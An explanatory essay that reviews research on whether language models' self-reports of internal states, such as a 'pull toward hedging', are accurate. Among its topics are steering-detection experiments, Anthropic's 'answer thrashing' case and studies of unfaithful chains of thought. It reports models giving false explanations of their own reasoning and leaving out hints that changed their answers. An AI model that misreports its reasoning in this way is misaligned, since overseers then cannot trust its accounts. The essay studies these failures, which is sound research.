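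The ratings weren't specific to the state in question, either. In one comparison, for six of the seven models, a rating matched the probe for its own state less closely, on average, than it matched whichever of the three other probes it matched best. This test is a little harsh, since one of three other probes may match better by chance. But the models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, almost as closely as with their ratings of "the assistant". In larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, ratings of the model and the user were somewhat more distinct, but the models' ratings of themselves didn't track their own prior states any better.

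The researchers take no position on whether the models feel anything, and the probes may measure the emotion in the text rather than a state behind it. The result still poses a problem for the usual test of causation. If steering a state changes the report, that shows the state can affect the report, but not that the report normally reflects the state accurately.

### Confident accounts that are wrong

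Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while a parallel path computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

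Claude would probably give that explanation for almost any sum, in any conversation, because its training data are full of people explaining addition this way. The explanation has a cause, is consistent, and describes a method that would work, but it is false, which the researchers could tell only by looking inside the network.

Models also leave influences out of their reports. In their 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues examined the chains of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. They gave models questions with and without a hint at the answer, and looked at cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The models needed no special access to find the hint, which was in the prompt, but they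 did need some way of knowing that it had changed their answer.

Plunkett and colleagues note that studies like this one test whether models volunteer what influenced them, whereas their own tests whether models can report it when asked. A model that omits a hint might admit to using it if asked. The omissions are therefore weak evidence that models can't report what influenced them, but they do mean that we can infer little from a model's silence about a bias.

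More recent work tests whether models can predict what would change their answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to judge claims about their own behaviour under altered conditions. Both improved substantially, even on prompts from a new source. But each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same claims, so the improvement seems to come from the training examples rather than from introspection.

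*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. The researchers gave a model's explanations of its answers to other models, which tried to predict its behaviour. These predictors did better with the model's own explanations than with explanations from models of other families, even stronger ones. Reasoning models could have this advantage because they can draw on their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, had an advantage too. But explainers from other families learned different concepts from different data, so a model's own explanations might be better only because the explainer thinks more like the model being explained.

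### What separates the successes from the failures?

The failures tend to occur where the training data supply a familiar but wrong answer. The usual explanation of addition is familiar, and so is the idea that a good assistant doesn't abandon correct answers under pressure. Nisbett and Wilson's students had an equally familiar explanation for choosing Tide. The random weights work as a test partly because no such answer exists. Nobody has written about how much Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, so GPT-4o had to get its answer from the effects of fine-tuning. By contrast, the claim that AI assistants are too cautious is very familiar. A model that says this about itself may well be right, but it would probably say so even if it were wrong.

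It also matters whether the network represents the relevant fact when it answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can learn to report what it would say to a particular prompt because processing the prompt produces that answer inside the network. A rate across thousands of situations exists only as a pattern in what the weights do, and isn't present in any single pass through the network. If this is right, the model can report the rate only if training has stored a description of it. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, so the models' reports partly described how they had behaved before. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o predicted single answers, and its predictions changed along with its behaviour.

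The models that described themselves as risk-seeking or reported Macbeth's weights were fine-tuned entirely on examples of those tendencies, including 50 of Macbeth's choices. This may be enough for a model to store a description of a tendency, even one that covers many situations. Ordinary post-training mixes many aims and rarely singles out one habit so clearly. It may single out Claude's uncertainty about its own experience, since Anthropic often traced that to character training. If so, Claude could describe that habit correctly for the same reason that GPT-4o can report Macbeth's weights, and still be guessing about its hedging on tax law.

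Even the best of these results concern what a model does. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the learned weights from the models' choices, so a correct report of the weights is a correct summary of those choices. The network need not contain five numbers that it multiplies and adds, just as Claude's network doesn't carry the 1 when it adds. Models sometimes get claims like "I hedge more than I should" right. "Something pulls me towards hedging" adds that the model was inclined to say one thing and that something moved it towards another. None of these experiments tests whether a model can distinguish being moved in this way from simply having the habit.

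## What do models' spontaneous complaints of being pulled show?

Sometimes a model writes something that contradicts its own reasoning, then complains about it unprompted. While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model could swing between two answers to the same problem in its reasoning and become distressed, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". This fits the usual meaning of a pull better than a habit of hedging does, because the model works out one answer and writes another.

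### The demon and the number 48

Anthropic's published example is a geometry problem. To find the area S of a triangle, the model had to solve −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. It first wrote 48 with a tick beside it, then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24, and gave 48 as its final answer. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident". After more failed corrections it added, "I think a demon has possessed me", and later it blamed its fingers. In its reply after this reasoning, it correctly derived S = 24 on one line and gave the area as 48 on the next.

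The model was biased towards 48 because training rewarded it for matching a stored answer to this problem, and that answer was wrong. Anthropic thinks the model memorised 48 but could still do the algebra, so the memorised answer conflicted with the one it worked out.

Anthropic also looked for the memorised answer inside the network. It traced the model's "48" to a "say 48" feature using an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. This feature was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic then applied an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, to a token from the problem. The oracle's description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

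This bias came from training, but Anthropic could look up the faulty answer and then find signs of it in the activations. Nobody has comparable evidence for the pull towards hedging that Mythos Preview reported.

Some retellings exaggerate the conflict. The transcript shows the model writing the correct answer, 24, several times, once in capitals as the answer, but *When the Seam Shows* (Parker, 2026), an essay co-credited to Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes a model that worked out the correct answer and was unable to write it. The model mostly reached 24 when it did the algebra and 48 when it stated a result, though it also did the reverse. A bias in the logits would produce this pattern if it were stronger in some contexts than in others. The 48s already in the context may also have made later ones more likely.

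### Later cases and signs of emotion

Anthropic found answer thrashing again in Mythos Preview, in roughly 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, about 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned something like an empty list. It also thrashed over variable names in code, so Anthropic widened its explanation from wrongly labelled answers to memorised sequences in general. Anthropic doesn't expect the behaviour to occur at an appreciable rate outside training.

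Anthropic also measured the activation of emotion representations in Mythos Preview, averaged over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" followed the opposite pattern. A summary page called *Answer Thrashing* repeats these findings correctly and adds that the model is "aware something is wrong".

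That seems fair, but the model could have become aware by reading its own text, since the signs of emotion appeared when the wrong answer did. If they had appeared earlier, while the bias was active but had not yet affected the text, they would be much better evidence that the model registered the bias itself.

Similar signs appear when the obstacle is outside the model. In another test, a software tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem. Its representation of "frustrated" peaked early, while its representation of "desperate" built up gradually. In a code comment, it called one of its workarounds a "desperate hack". In Opus 4.6, a feature for frustration was active during some thrashing, but also when the model was stuck on an integral and kept arriving at I = I.

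A feature for panic and anxiety was also active during thrashing, but Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5 per cent of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task for which training gives a reward). The figures for Mythos Preview imply that Opus 4.6 thrashed in about 0.03 per cent of transcripts. If the two rates are comparable, at most about 7 per cent of the episodes with this feature active involved thrashing. The panic may be a real internal state, but it is weak evidence of whether something is pulling the model towards a particular word.

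### What did the model know about its bias?

The content claim holds up well in the geometry example. The model said that it kept writing 48, and it did have a bias towards 48. It was wrong about the cause, which was neither an accident nor a demon. On a generous reading, "demon" means that something other than the model's reasoning was producing the number. That is roughly true, but an observer would naturally conclude the same about anyone who kept writing 48 after calculating 24.

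The evidence for the access claim is much weaker, because the model could have produced the complaint just from reading the repeated 48s in its own text. Anthropic traced the causes of the answer "48", but it doesn't report tracing the causes of the complaint. If the "say 48" feature contributed directly to the words "by accident", and not only through the 48s already in the text, that would be some evidence of access.

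We also don't know how often a model with such a bias complains. By definition, a thrashing model notices a conflict, so a model that memorised 48 and wrote it without any sign of conflict would not be counted. Anthropic says it often saw thrashing where the training label was wrong, but it doesn't say how often models trained on wrong labels thrashed. Without that rate, we can't tell what to infer from the absence of a complaint.

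Opus 4.6 gave a more polished account when Anthropic interviewed it about answer thrashing before release. It said that "feeling pulled by a force you can't control" might be a genuinely bad experience, if it has experiences at all. It said this while discussing the phenomenon rather than during an episode, and two of the three instances interviewed had seen a draft of the system card, the constitution or both. The argument may still be good, but it is not new evidence of what happened when the model wrote 48.

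In separate automated tests, Opus 4.6 also mentioned a "deep, trained pull toward accommodation" in itself. Training is a plausible cause, but Anthropic reports no measurement of this pull. In the geometry problem, the pull was real, but the model attributed it to a demon. If the model could detect where its biases came from, it should have been able to name training in both cases. It seems more likely that the model picked an explanation to suit the situation, although the demon may have been a joke.

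Later Claude models have asked for more checks of this kind. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to verify its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The concern Claude Opus 5 expressed most often was the integrity of its self-reports, and Anthropic reports that it often says it can't introspect reliably. These cautions are sensible, though training could have taught the models to express them too.

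### "Wait, that's not right"

We can test whether a complaint comes from the text by giving the same text to a model without the bias. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) did this for a related behaviour, which they call endogenous steering resistance, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They pushed models off topic and found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the push was still active.

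The researchers asked 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet. At every token the model wrote, they added the direction of one feature unrelated to the question. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features. In one example, they asked Llama how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. Llama began writing about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a much better explanation that still mentioned Snell's law from optics.

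The researchers adjusted each push so that the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the attempts and counted a new one only when the text explicitly started again. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and recovered, meaning its last attempt scored higher than its first, in 3.8 per cent. Four smaller models recovered in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. Pushes from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate in the large model (3.6 per cent), so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

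No model restarted in any of the 7,892 trials without a push, but the replies in those trials also stayed on topic, so there was nothing to correct. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether Llama's remark was a response to the push itself or to the off-topic text.

To separate them, McKenzie and colleagues used the opening of a steered, off-topic reply to start a new reply, which Llama then continued without steering.

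| Condition | Restarts | Restarts that improved the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No push, first 500 characters supplied | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No push, first 1,100 characters supplied | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No push, first 1,500 characters supplied | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No push, first 2,000 characters supplied | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Push throughout, same questions, nothing supplied | 2–3% | about 50% |

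The off-topic text alone was enough to produce the remark. The push seems to have made it less likely, if anything. Taking 2.5 per cent for the steered replies and 11 per cent as the average for the others, we get

P(remark | push, off-topic text) / P(remark | no push, off-topic text) ≈ 0.025 / 0.11 ≈ 0.23

Once we have seen the off-topic text, "wait, that's not right" should make us somewhat less confident that a push is still active. The ratio is rough because the steered replies didn't all begin with the supplied text. Even so, it shows that a remark that is excellent evidence of a push on its own can stop being evidence for it once we can read the transcript.

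"That's not right" was also a true statement about the answer, not a claim about the model's internal states. A model that wrote "something is pushing me towards body positions" would be making a claim about its internal states, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test claims of that sort.

### What the text doesn't explain

It is harder to explain how Llama stays on topic after the remark while the push continues. Text that is already on topic should help, so the researchers tested how much it does. For 447 successful recoveries, they compared the text after the correction with two alternatives. They applied the same push in all three cases, and a judge scored only the continuation.

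| What came before the continuation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length, written without a push | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text therefore accounts for about 22 of the 46 points gained. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could arise because the correction is especially helpful context, because it triggers internal mechanisms, or because the model uses the push itself as information about what to suppress. Only the last explanation would come close to the access claim.

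Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the cases. The 447 cases were all successful recoveries, so the third group was selected for good second attempts, but the continuations in the other two groups weren't. A fairer comparison would keep each correction, generate several new continuations from it under the same push, and score all of them.

Some evidence suggests that particular internal features contribute to the restarts. The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. When they set these features to zero, restarts fell from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Removing random features with similar activity caused no fall. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features reduced recoveries from about 12 in 239 trials to about 9 in 238, a difference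 too small to conclude much from.

These features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in replies that needed no correction. But a network can represent "this answer doesn't fit the question" by comparing the two texts, so the features could be real without detecting the steering. About half of the 26 features were no more active, or less active, in off-topic text than in on-topic text, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit.

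Instructions had a much larger effect than removing features. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but those restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. How often a model makes the remark therefore depends heavily on its prompt and training, so it is a poor measure of how well the model monitors itself.

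### Do invented words match activations?

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) tests whether a model's words match its activations in much longer self-reports. Its "Pull Methodology" prompts a model to make 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", inventing words for whatever it finds. Dadfar uses "pull" to mean one of these observations, not a bias. The prompt also allows the model to report nothing.

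He ran this 50 times on Llama 3.1 70B and counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular" in each run. He also measured the size of the activation vector h at layer 5 of 80 for every token, and calculated how well the size at one token predicted the size at the next:

autocorrelation = correlation between ‖hₜ‖ and ‖hₜ₋₁‖

Runs with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44). In 25 passages on topics such as roller coasters and knitting, "loop" words were about nine times as common as in those runs, but the correlation was only 0.05. Dadfar concludes that the words track what the network is doing only when the model examines itself.

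The samples are too small to establish this difference. With 50 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.44 is about 0.18 to 0.64, and with 25 passages, the interval for a correlation of 0.05 is about −0.35 to 0.44. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10. The table gives the results of this test for all five pairs of words and measures for which Dadfar reports both correlations without steering.

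| Model and word family | Activation measure | Self-examination | Description | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Llama, "surge" | Largest activation | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, "mirror" | Slow oscillation | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "expand" | Slow oscillation | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "resonance" | Largest activation | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

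The results for Qwen 2.5-32B are stronger, especially for "mirror". "Expand" is less convincing because its correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.30 when Dadfar uses ranks, so a few extreme runs probably account for much of the correlation. "Surge" matched the activations at least as well when the model described things like ocean waves as when it examined itself, so a word can track an activation measure without any self-examination.

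Dadfar also had many pairs to choose from. He defined five word families for Llama and measured six properties of its activations, which makes 30 possible pairs. We would expect one or two to reach p < 0.05 by chance. He says he specified nine tests in advance, and all nine remain significant after his correction for multiple testing, but he didn't preregister them. He also reports other pairs that failed. If we corrected for all 30, the p-value for "loop" would rise from 0.002 to 0.06.

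Dadfar's check with ordinary words raises a further problem. Of 50 tests on words such as "the", "system" and "pull", 16 were statistically significant, when chance would produce two or three. Most of the 16 involved a measure that rises with text length, which he then corrected for. But "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" did. Dadfar discounts this result because "pull" is part of the method. A simpler explanation is that the list's format affects both the words and the activations.

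A run that keeps repeating itself might have more regular activations, and a model reading its own repetitive text might well call it a loop. The descriptive passages seem to have been ordinary prose, so they don't rule this out. In his earlier work on commercial models, Dadfar asked for a long numbered list about a forest at dawn, but he had no access to those models' activations. Running that task on Llama and Qwen would be a better control. He suggests testing whether autocorrelation rises near the word "loop" within a single run, since all his results compare whole runs.

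Even a solid correlation would leave it unclear what "loop" means. Autocorrelation here concerns only the size of successive activation vectors, and vectors of similar size can point in quite different directions. Dadfar matched the words to the measures because they seemed to go together, and nothing in the experiment shows that the model was describing what he measured. He grants that his results don't show self-knowledge.

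Dadfar is the paper's only author and works independently, though he has published his data and code. The only replication in the paper is his own set of Qwen runs, and it doesn't repeat the Llama result because the words and measures linked in Qwen differ from those linked in Llama. A proper replication would choose one word and one measure in advance, such as "mirror" and slow oscillation in Qwen, and test the link on new runs, with a numbered list about something else as the control.

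## Does training models to introspect make their reports better evidence?

Most experiments so far have used models that nobody had trained to report their internal states accurately. Claude Opus 4.1 missed about 80 per cent of the pushes in Lindsey's tests, and post-training may increase such misses by teaching models to deny that they have internal states. Gemma reported far more pushes after researchers removed its refusal direction. If training can suppress correct reports, it may also be able to produce them. Researchers know the right answer when they apply a push, so they can train a model on it directly.

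### How well can models learn to detect a push?

In *Steering Awareness*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to report injected vectors for 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1 per cent of the injected vectors. Afterwards, five detected between 85 and 96 per cent, while Llama 3 8B and a DeepSeek model reached only 43 and 50 per cent. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5 per cent and named the right concept in 71.2 per cent of trials. No model gave a false positive on the controls, which had no injected vector.

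With 125 control trials, the true false-positive rate could still be about 2.4 per cent. Even at that rate, a "yes" from the trained Qwen would be about 40 times as likely with a push of this kind as without one. Training makes a bigger difference to what we can learn from a "no". If the probability of a push is 0.20 beforehand, a "no" from the trained Qwen lowers it to about 0.01, whereas a "no" from the untrained Opus 4.1 lowers it only to 0.17.

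The false-positive rate of zero depends on the set-up. When the researchers varied the token position of the injection, Gemma 2 9B gave false positives in 4 to 6 per cent of control trials. A version trained on injections a quarter of the way through the network claimed to detect something in every control trial.

Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, got even better results from Gemma-3-27B. They used weaker pushes than most earlier experiments and injected them only while the model read the prompt. They trained one version to say whether there was a push and another to name the concept as well. Both versions detected every push toward a new concept and gave no false positives. The second named 84.6 per cent of the concepts correctly, and some of its mistakes were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

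Before this training, Gemma reported 37.2 per cent of the pushes but also claimed to detect a push in 75.4 per cent of the controls, so a "yes" was evidence against a push. (The same model gave no false positives with Lindsey's prompt.) Thompson and colleagues also checked whether the trained models said yes to everything when steered. Models trained with smaller adapters, which change the weights in a more restricted way, were more prone to this, so they used a larger one. Their check had only 24 questions.

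Macar and colleagues needed much less training. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, they left Gemma-3-27B's weights unchanged and trained a single vector, which they added at layer 29 in every trial. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised Gemma's detection rate by 74.7 percentage points and the rate at which it both detected and named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

### What does a trained detector respond to?

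The detectors in *Steering Awareness* respond to a fairly narrow range of vectors. Rivera and Africa made new vectors by other methods, scaled them to the usual size and compared their directions with those of the training vectors. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| How the researchers made the vector | Similarity to the training vectors | Detection |
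|---|---|---|
| The training method | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression | 0.70 | 64% |
| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

A "no" from this model is therefore very weak evidence that it wasn't pushed in an unfamiliar direction. The training data may partly explain this. One in eight examples contained a random vector, and because the vector had no meaning, the researchers trained the models to reply that they detected nothing, even though the disturbance was real.

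Rivera and Africa expected detection to depend on direction. If activations for a given prompt normally vary around an average μ, with covariance Σ (a matrix describing how much they vary in each direction), then under standard statistical assumptions the best test for a known vector v uses the score

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

The score measures how far the observed activation, h′, has moved from the normal one along v, giving less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway. Such a detector should start working quite suddenly as the push gets stronger. Gemma detected none of the pushes at a strength of 0.5, 56 per cent at 1 and 94 per cent at 2.

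A permanent bias from training would be part of both h′ and μ, so the subtraction would remove it. A detector trained before the model acquired the bias could in principle still respond to it, if later training did not change the detector. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* notes more generally that models trained in this way report events outside their normal functioning, such as injected steering, but not states that occur naturally.

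### Learning where the push is

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) replicated the finding that pushes raise Llama 3.1 8B's score for "yes" as much on unrelated factual questions as on questions about the push. (In one appendix, they take the same near-perfect correlation as proof that the model's "yes" is genuine, which can't be right if the control questions shift equally.) Because of this finding, they avoided yes-or-no questions and trained models to identify which of ten sentences had a push, as in their earlier study. They also tested the models on comparing the strengths of pushes.

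Llama 3.2 1B improved most. Its accuracy at finding the sentence, averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, rose from 9.6 to 60.6 per cent. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and training on random vectors raised accuracy only to 14.9 per cent. Average accuracy also rose for the larger 3B and 8B models, to 34.7 and 28.3 per cent. They had already reached 100 per cent at their best settings before training, so training mainly widened the range of layers and strengths at which they could find the sentence.

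Hahami and colleagues also claim that the training transfers to comparing strengths, citing a rise in the 1B model's average on that task from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent. But a model that ignored the pushes and always chose the first sentence would score 50 per cent, because the researchers swapped the strengths between the two sentences. The version that was best at finding the sentence averaged only 47.8 per cent at comparing strengths. The evidence of transfer is better at the best settings, where accuracy rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent.

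Even perfect accuracy at finding the sentence where a thought was injected wouldn't show that a model can tell whether there was an injection at all. That is usually what we want to know when a model reports, for example, a pull towards hedging. Every training example contained an injection, and the researchers began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply the location.

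### Uncovering an ability or installing a detector?

These results may mean that the models could already detect pushes, and training got them to say so. The best evidence for this is Macar and colleagues' vector. It is the same in every trial, so it can't contain information about whether there is a push. The network's original weights must distinguish pushes from controls. The researchers conclude that the vector makes Gemma more likely to report what it already detects. This fits their finding that part of the vector favours "yes" in general, which would help overcome Gemma's default "no".

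However, the trained model reaches its answer slightly differently than usual. With the vector in place, the leading gate feature matters less and features in later layers matter more.

Some evidence also suggests that the ability begins before post-training. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Fornasiere and co-workers added noise to OLMo's activations and found that the model learned to locate it during pretraining. This does not conflict with the finding that OLMo could not tell pushes from controls until a later stage of training, because locating a disturbance is a different task from reporting that one exists.

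Singh and colleagues raise the other possibility, that fine-tuning adds a mechanism that works only for the trained task. The narrow range of the detectors in *Steering Awareness* supports this. Rivera and Africa found that in the trained model, the layers after the injection gradually turn different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which the model then uses to detect the injection. The untrained model transforms the vectors in a similarly regular way but towards a different direction, and adding the result to the trained model doesn't produce a detection. Rivera and Africa describe training as redirecting an existing computation.

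That description doesn't settle much, because almost any vector added to the residual stream leaves a regular trace in later layers. An outside classifier might be able to detect the trace even if the untrained model wasn't using it to monitor itself. The untrained model lacked a link from the trace to a report, and fine-tuning seems to have created that link for one family of vectors.

If training uncovered a general capacity for introspection, it should also improve other kinds of self-report. Mostly it hasn't:

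| What the training taught | Other task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether there is a push (Thompson and colleagues) | Naming the injected concept | 0% | 2.6% |
| Detecting and naming a push (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | Recognising replies that it didn't write | 36.3% | 16.1% |
| Detecting and naming a push (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | Mentioning a hint that changed its answer to a science question | 44.6% | 19.4% |

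The second row is less bad than it looks, because Gemma also became less likely to disown replies it had written (false alarms fell from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent). When it said "I didn't write that", this was therefore nearly as good evidence as before, but it said so less often. It was about 5 times as likely to disown a planted reply as one of its own, down from 6.5 times. Its replies also became much shorter, which may explain why it left out more hints. Macar and colleagues suspect that training it on short, confident answers caused both changes, and they think general improvements would probably require broader training.

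Thompson and colleagues also told Gemma to think or not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, and neither kind of training significantly changed how far its activations followed the instruction. In another test, they asked it about properties of an injected concept without naming the concept, such as whether it was a living thing. The trained versions did no better than the original. The version trained to give names sometimes just gave the name, answering "Popes" when asked whether the injected concept was living or nonliving.

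These failures make a general self-model less likely, but they don't rule out introspection. The property tests had only about six concepts each, and training a model to answer with the injected word prepares it poorly for a task that forbids that answer. A model could also know its thoughts without being able to control them, just as a person can notice that they are humming a song and still struggle to stop.

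Resisting steering is also a separate ability from reporting it, so if a model reports being steered and then gives in, the report may still be true. Rivera and Africa steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions and found that the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the reason is that strong steering made the originals produce gibberish, while the trained versions still gave fluent wrong answers. The training also did more general damage. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B went from complying with 1 per cent of harmful requests to 23 per cent.

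*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports more encouraging results for models that learn to make decisions and to report on them. The models learned to report accurately long after they had learned to make the decisions, but their reports then improved sharply, and the ability transferred to some extent between tasks. This suggests that training can teach a model something broader than how to detect one kind of vector, though learning to act on a rule isn't enough to make a model report it.

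### Rewarding a description or its accuracy

All of this training used known answers. A developer could instead reward a model for describing itself in an approved way, and this would have a very different effect on its reports. Suppose that a fraction π of training cases contain a pull. The model reports it with probability p₁ when it is there and p₀ when it isn't. If the developer gives one point for every mention of a pull, the average reward is

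πp₁ + (1 − π)p₀

which is highest when both probabilities are 1. The model then reports a pull every time, and the report is equally likely whether or not there is one, so it is no evidence at all. In the earlier example, p₁ was 0.9 and p₀ was 0.8, so training of this kind would make the reports more consistent while removing the little evidence they provided.

If the developer gives the point only for correct answers, the average reward is

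πp₁ + (1 − π)(1 − p₀)

and false reports now cost the model points. Cutting p₀ from 0.8 to 0.1 while p₁ stays at 0.9 would raise the likelihood ratio from 1.125 to 9. The training cases need a reasonable number without a pull, however. If 95 per cent of them contain one, a model that always reports a pull already scores 0.95.

An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how rewarding descriptions can go wrong. Detection improved in most cases when the researchers trained models to prefer replies that affirm internal states over replies that deny them. But when they trained models only to imitate the affirming replies, the models often claimed to detect pushes indiscriminately.

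Checking reports for accuracy doesn't guarantee introspection either, because a model can earn the reward by using anything that correlates with the right answer, such as the conversation's topic. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on correct reports can produce this kind of causal bypassing. Models rely less on such cues when they are trained on cases where researchers change the internal signal directly. The paper notes that the resulting reports may still be direct translations of the signal, which would fail Lindsey's fourth condition.

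Researchers can also train models to answer questions about their internals that don't involve injected vectors, as long as the answers can be checked. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to explain, for example, which inputs activate a given internal feature, and scoring the explanations against what the network does. Models explained their own computations more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. This is better evidence of privileged access than detecting an injected vector, because the features are part of the model's normal processing.

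In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues identify the lack of known answers as the main obstacle to training models to report their habits of behaviour. They therefore fine-tune many copies of a model to have different habits, such as downplaying medical problems, and then train one adapter to make all the copies describe their habits. The adapter also works on copies that acquired their habits through very different training.

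The known answers don't have to match the model perfectly. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models often gave explanations that fitted their own behaviour better than the behaviour they were trained to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour as that behaviour changed.

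No developer has even approximate ground truth for the pull that Mythos Preview described, so anyone grading its remark during training could judge only whether it sounded honest and suitably modest.

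## How would one test a particular claim of an internal pull?

Suppose a model reports noticing a pull towards hedging, and we can run the model ourselves and alter its activations. The report is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which questions the pull affects or how much the model would hedge without it. So we have to turn it into predictions, preferably before collecting any data.

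If the pull is a default, as Mythos Preview described its own pull, the model should hedge on many subjects, even on questions it nearly always gets right, and it should hedge less when we weaken the suspected bias. These predictions test the content claim. If the access claim is true, the model's reports should change when the bias changes, even if the text it can read stays the same.

### Measuring the hedging

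We can measure hedging without asking the model about it, most simply by counting words from a list. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) uses a list of 536 terms to compare AI drafts of medical notes with clinicians' final versions. Three reviewers judged that 386 of the terms made a statement less certain and 46, such as "definitely", made it more certain. Counting all 536 would therefore be misleading, and even with a good list, we couldn't tell from the count whether a hedge was justified.

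To test a model's claim that it is pulled towards hedging too much, we need to know whether its answers were right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A model could therefore hedge too much on easy questions and far too little on hard ones, so the claim has to specify which questions it covers. For easy questions, we might choose 500 from ten subjects that the model answers correctly in at least 19 of 20 attempts. If it hedges on 30 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

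We then need to know how much the model would hedge without the bias. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats expressed uncertainty as a direction in activation space, and that direction is a natural candidate for the bias. We could find it by subtracting the activations for blunt answers from those for hedged versions of the same answers, then remove it as Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction. If hedging on the easy questions falls to 12 per cent and the answers stay correct, the content claim has good support. We should also check the hard questions, because a direction that also carries the model's justified doubts isn't simply a bias.

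### Asking without giving the answer away

Next, we ask the model about the pull in a new conversation that contains no document about its character. It should answer with a single letter, so that none of its own hedged wording comes before the answer.

A claim about a general habit can be tested in a new conversation. But if the model says that something was pulling at it a moment ago, we have to ask about that moment, and asking changes the state. In *Don't Ask*, the latest version of their study of numerical ratings, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared questions about feelings with a question about the length of the previous reply. Both shifted the models' probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Neutral wording therefore doesn't solve the problem, and researchers need to measure the state before they ask.

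We should also ask the model about pulls it doesn't have. These should be about as plausible as a pull towards hedging, such as a pull towards flattery or towards giving too many examples, because absurd ones are too easy to deny. We would first measure the model's behaviour to make sure it has no such habit. The rate at which it still claims to have these pulls is the closest we can get to a false-positive rate for its remark about hedging.

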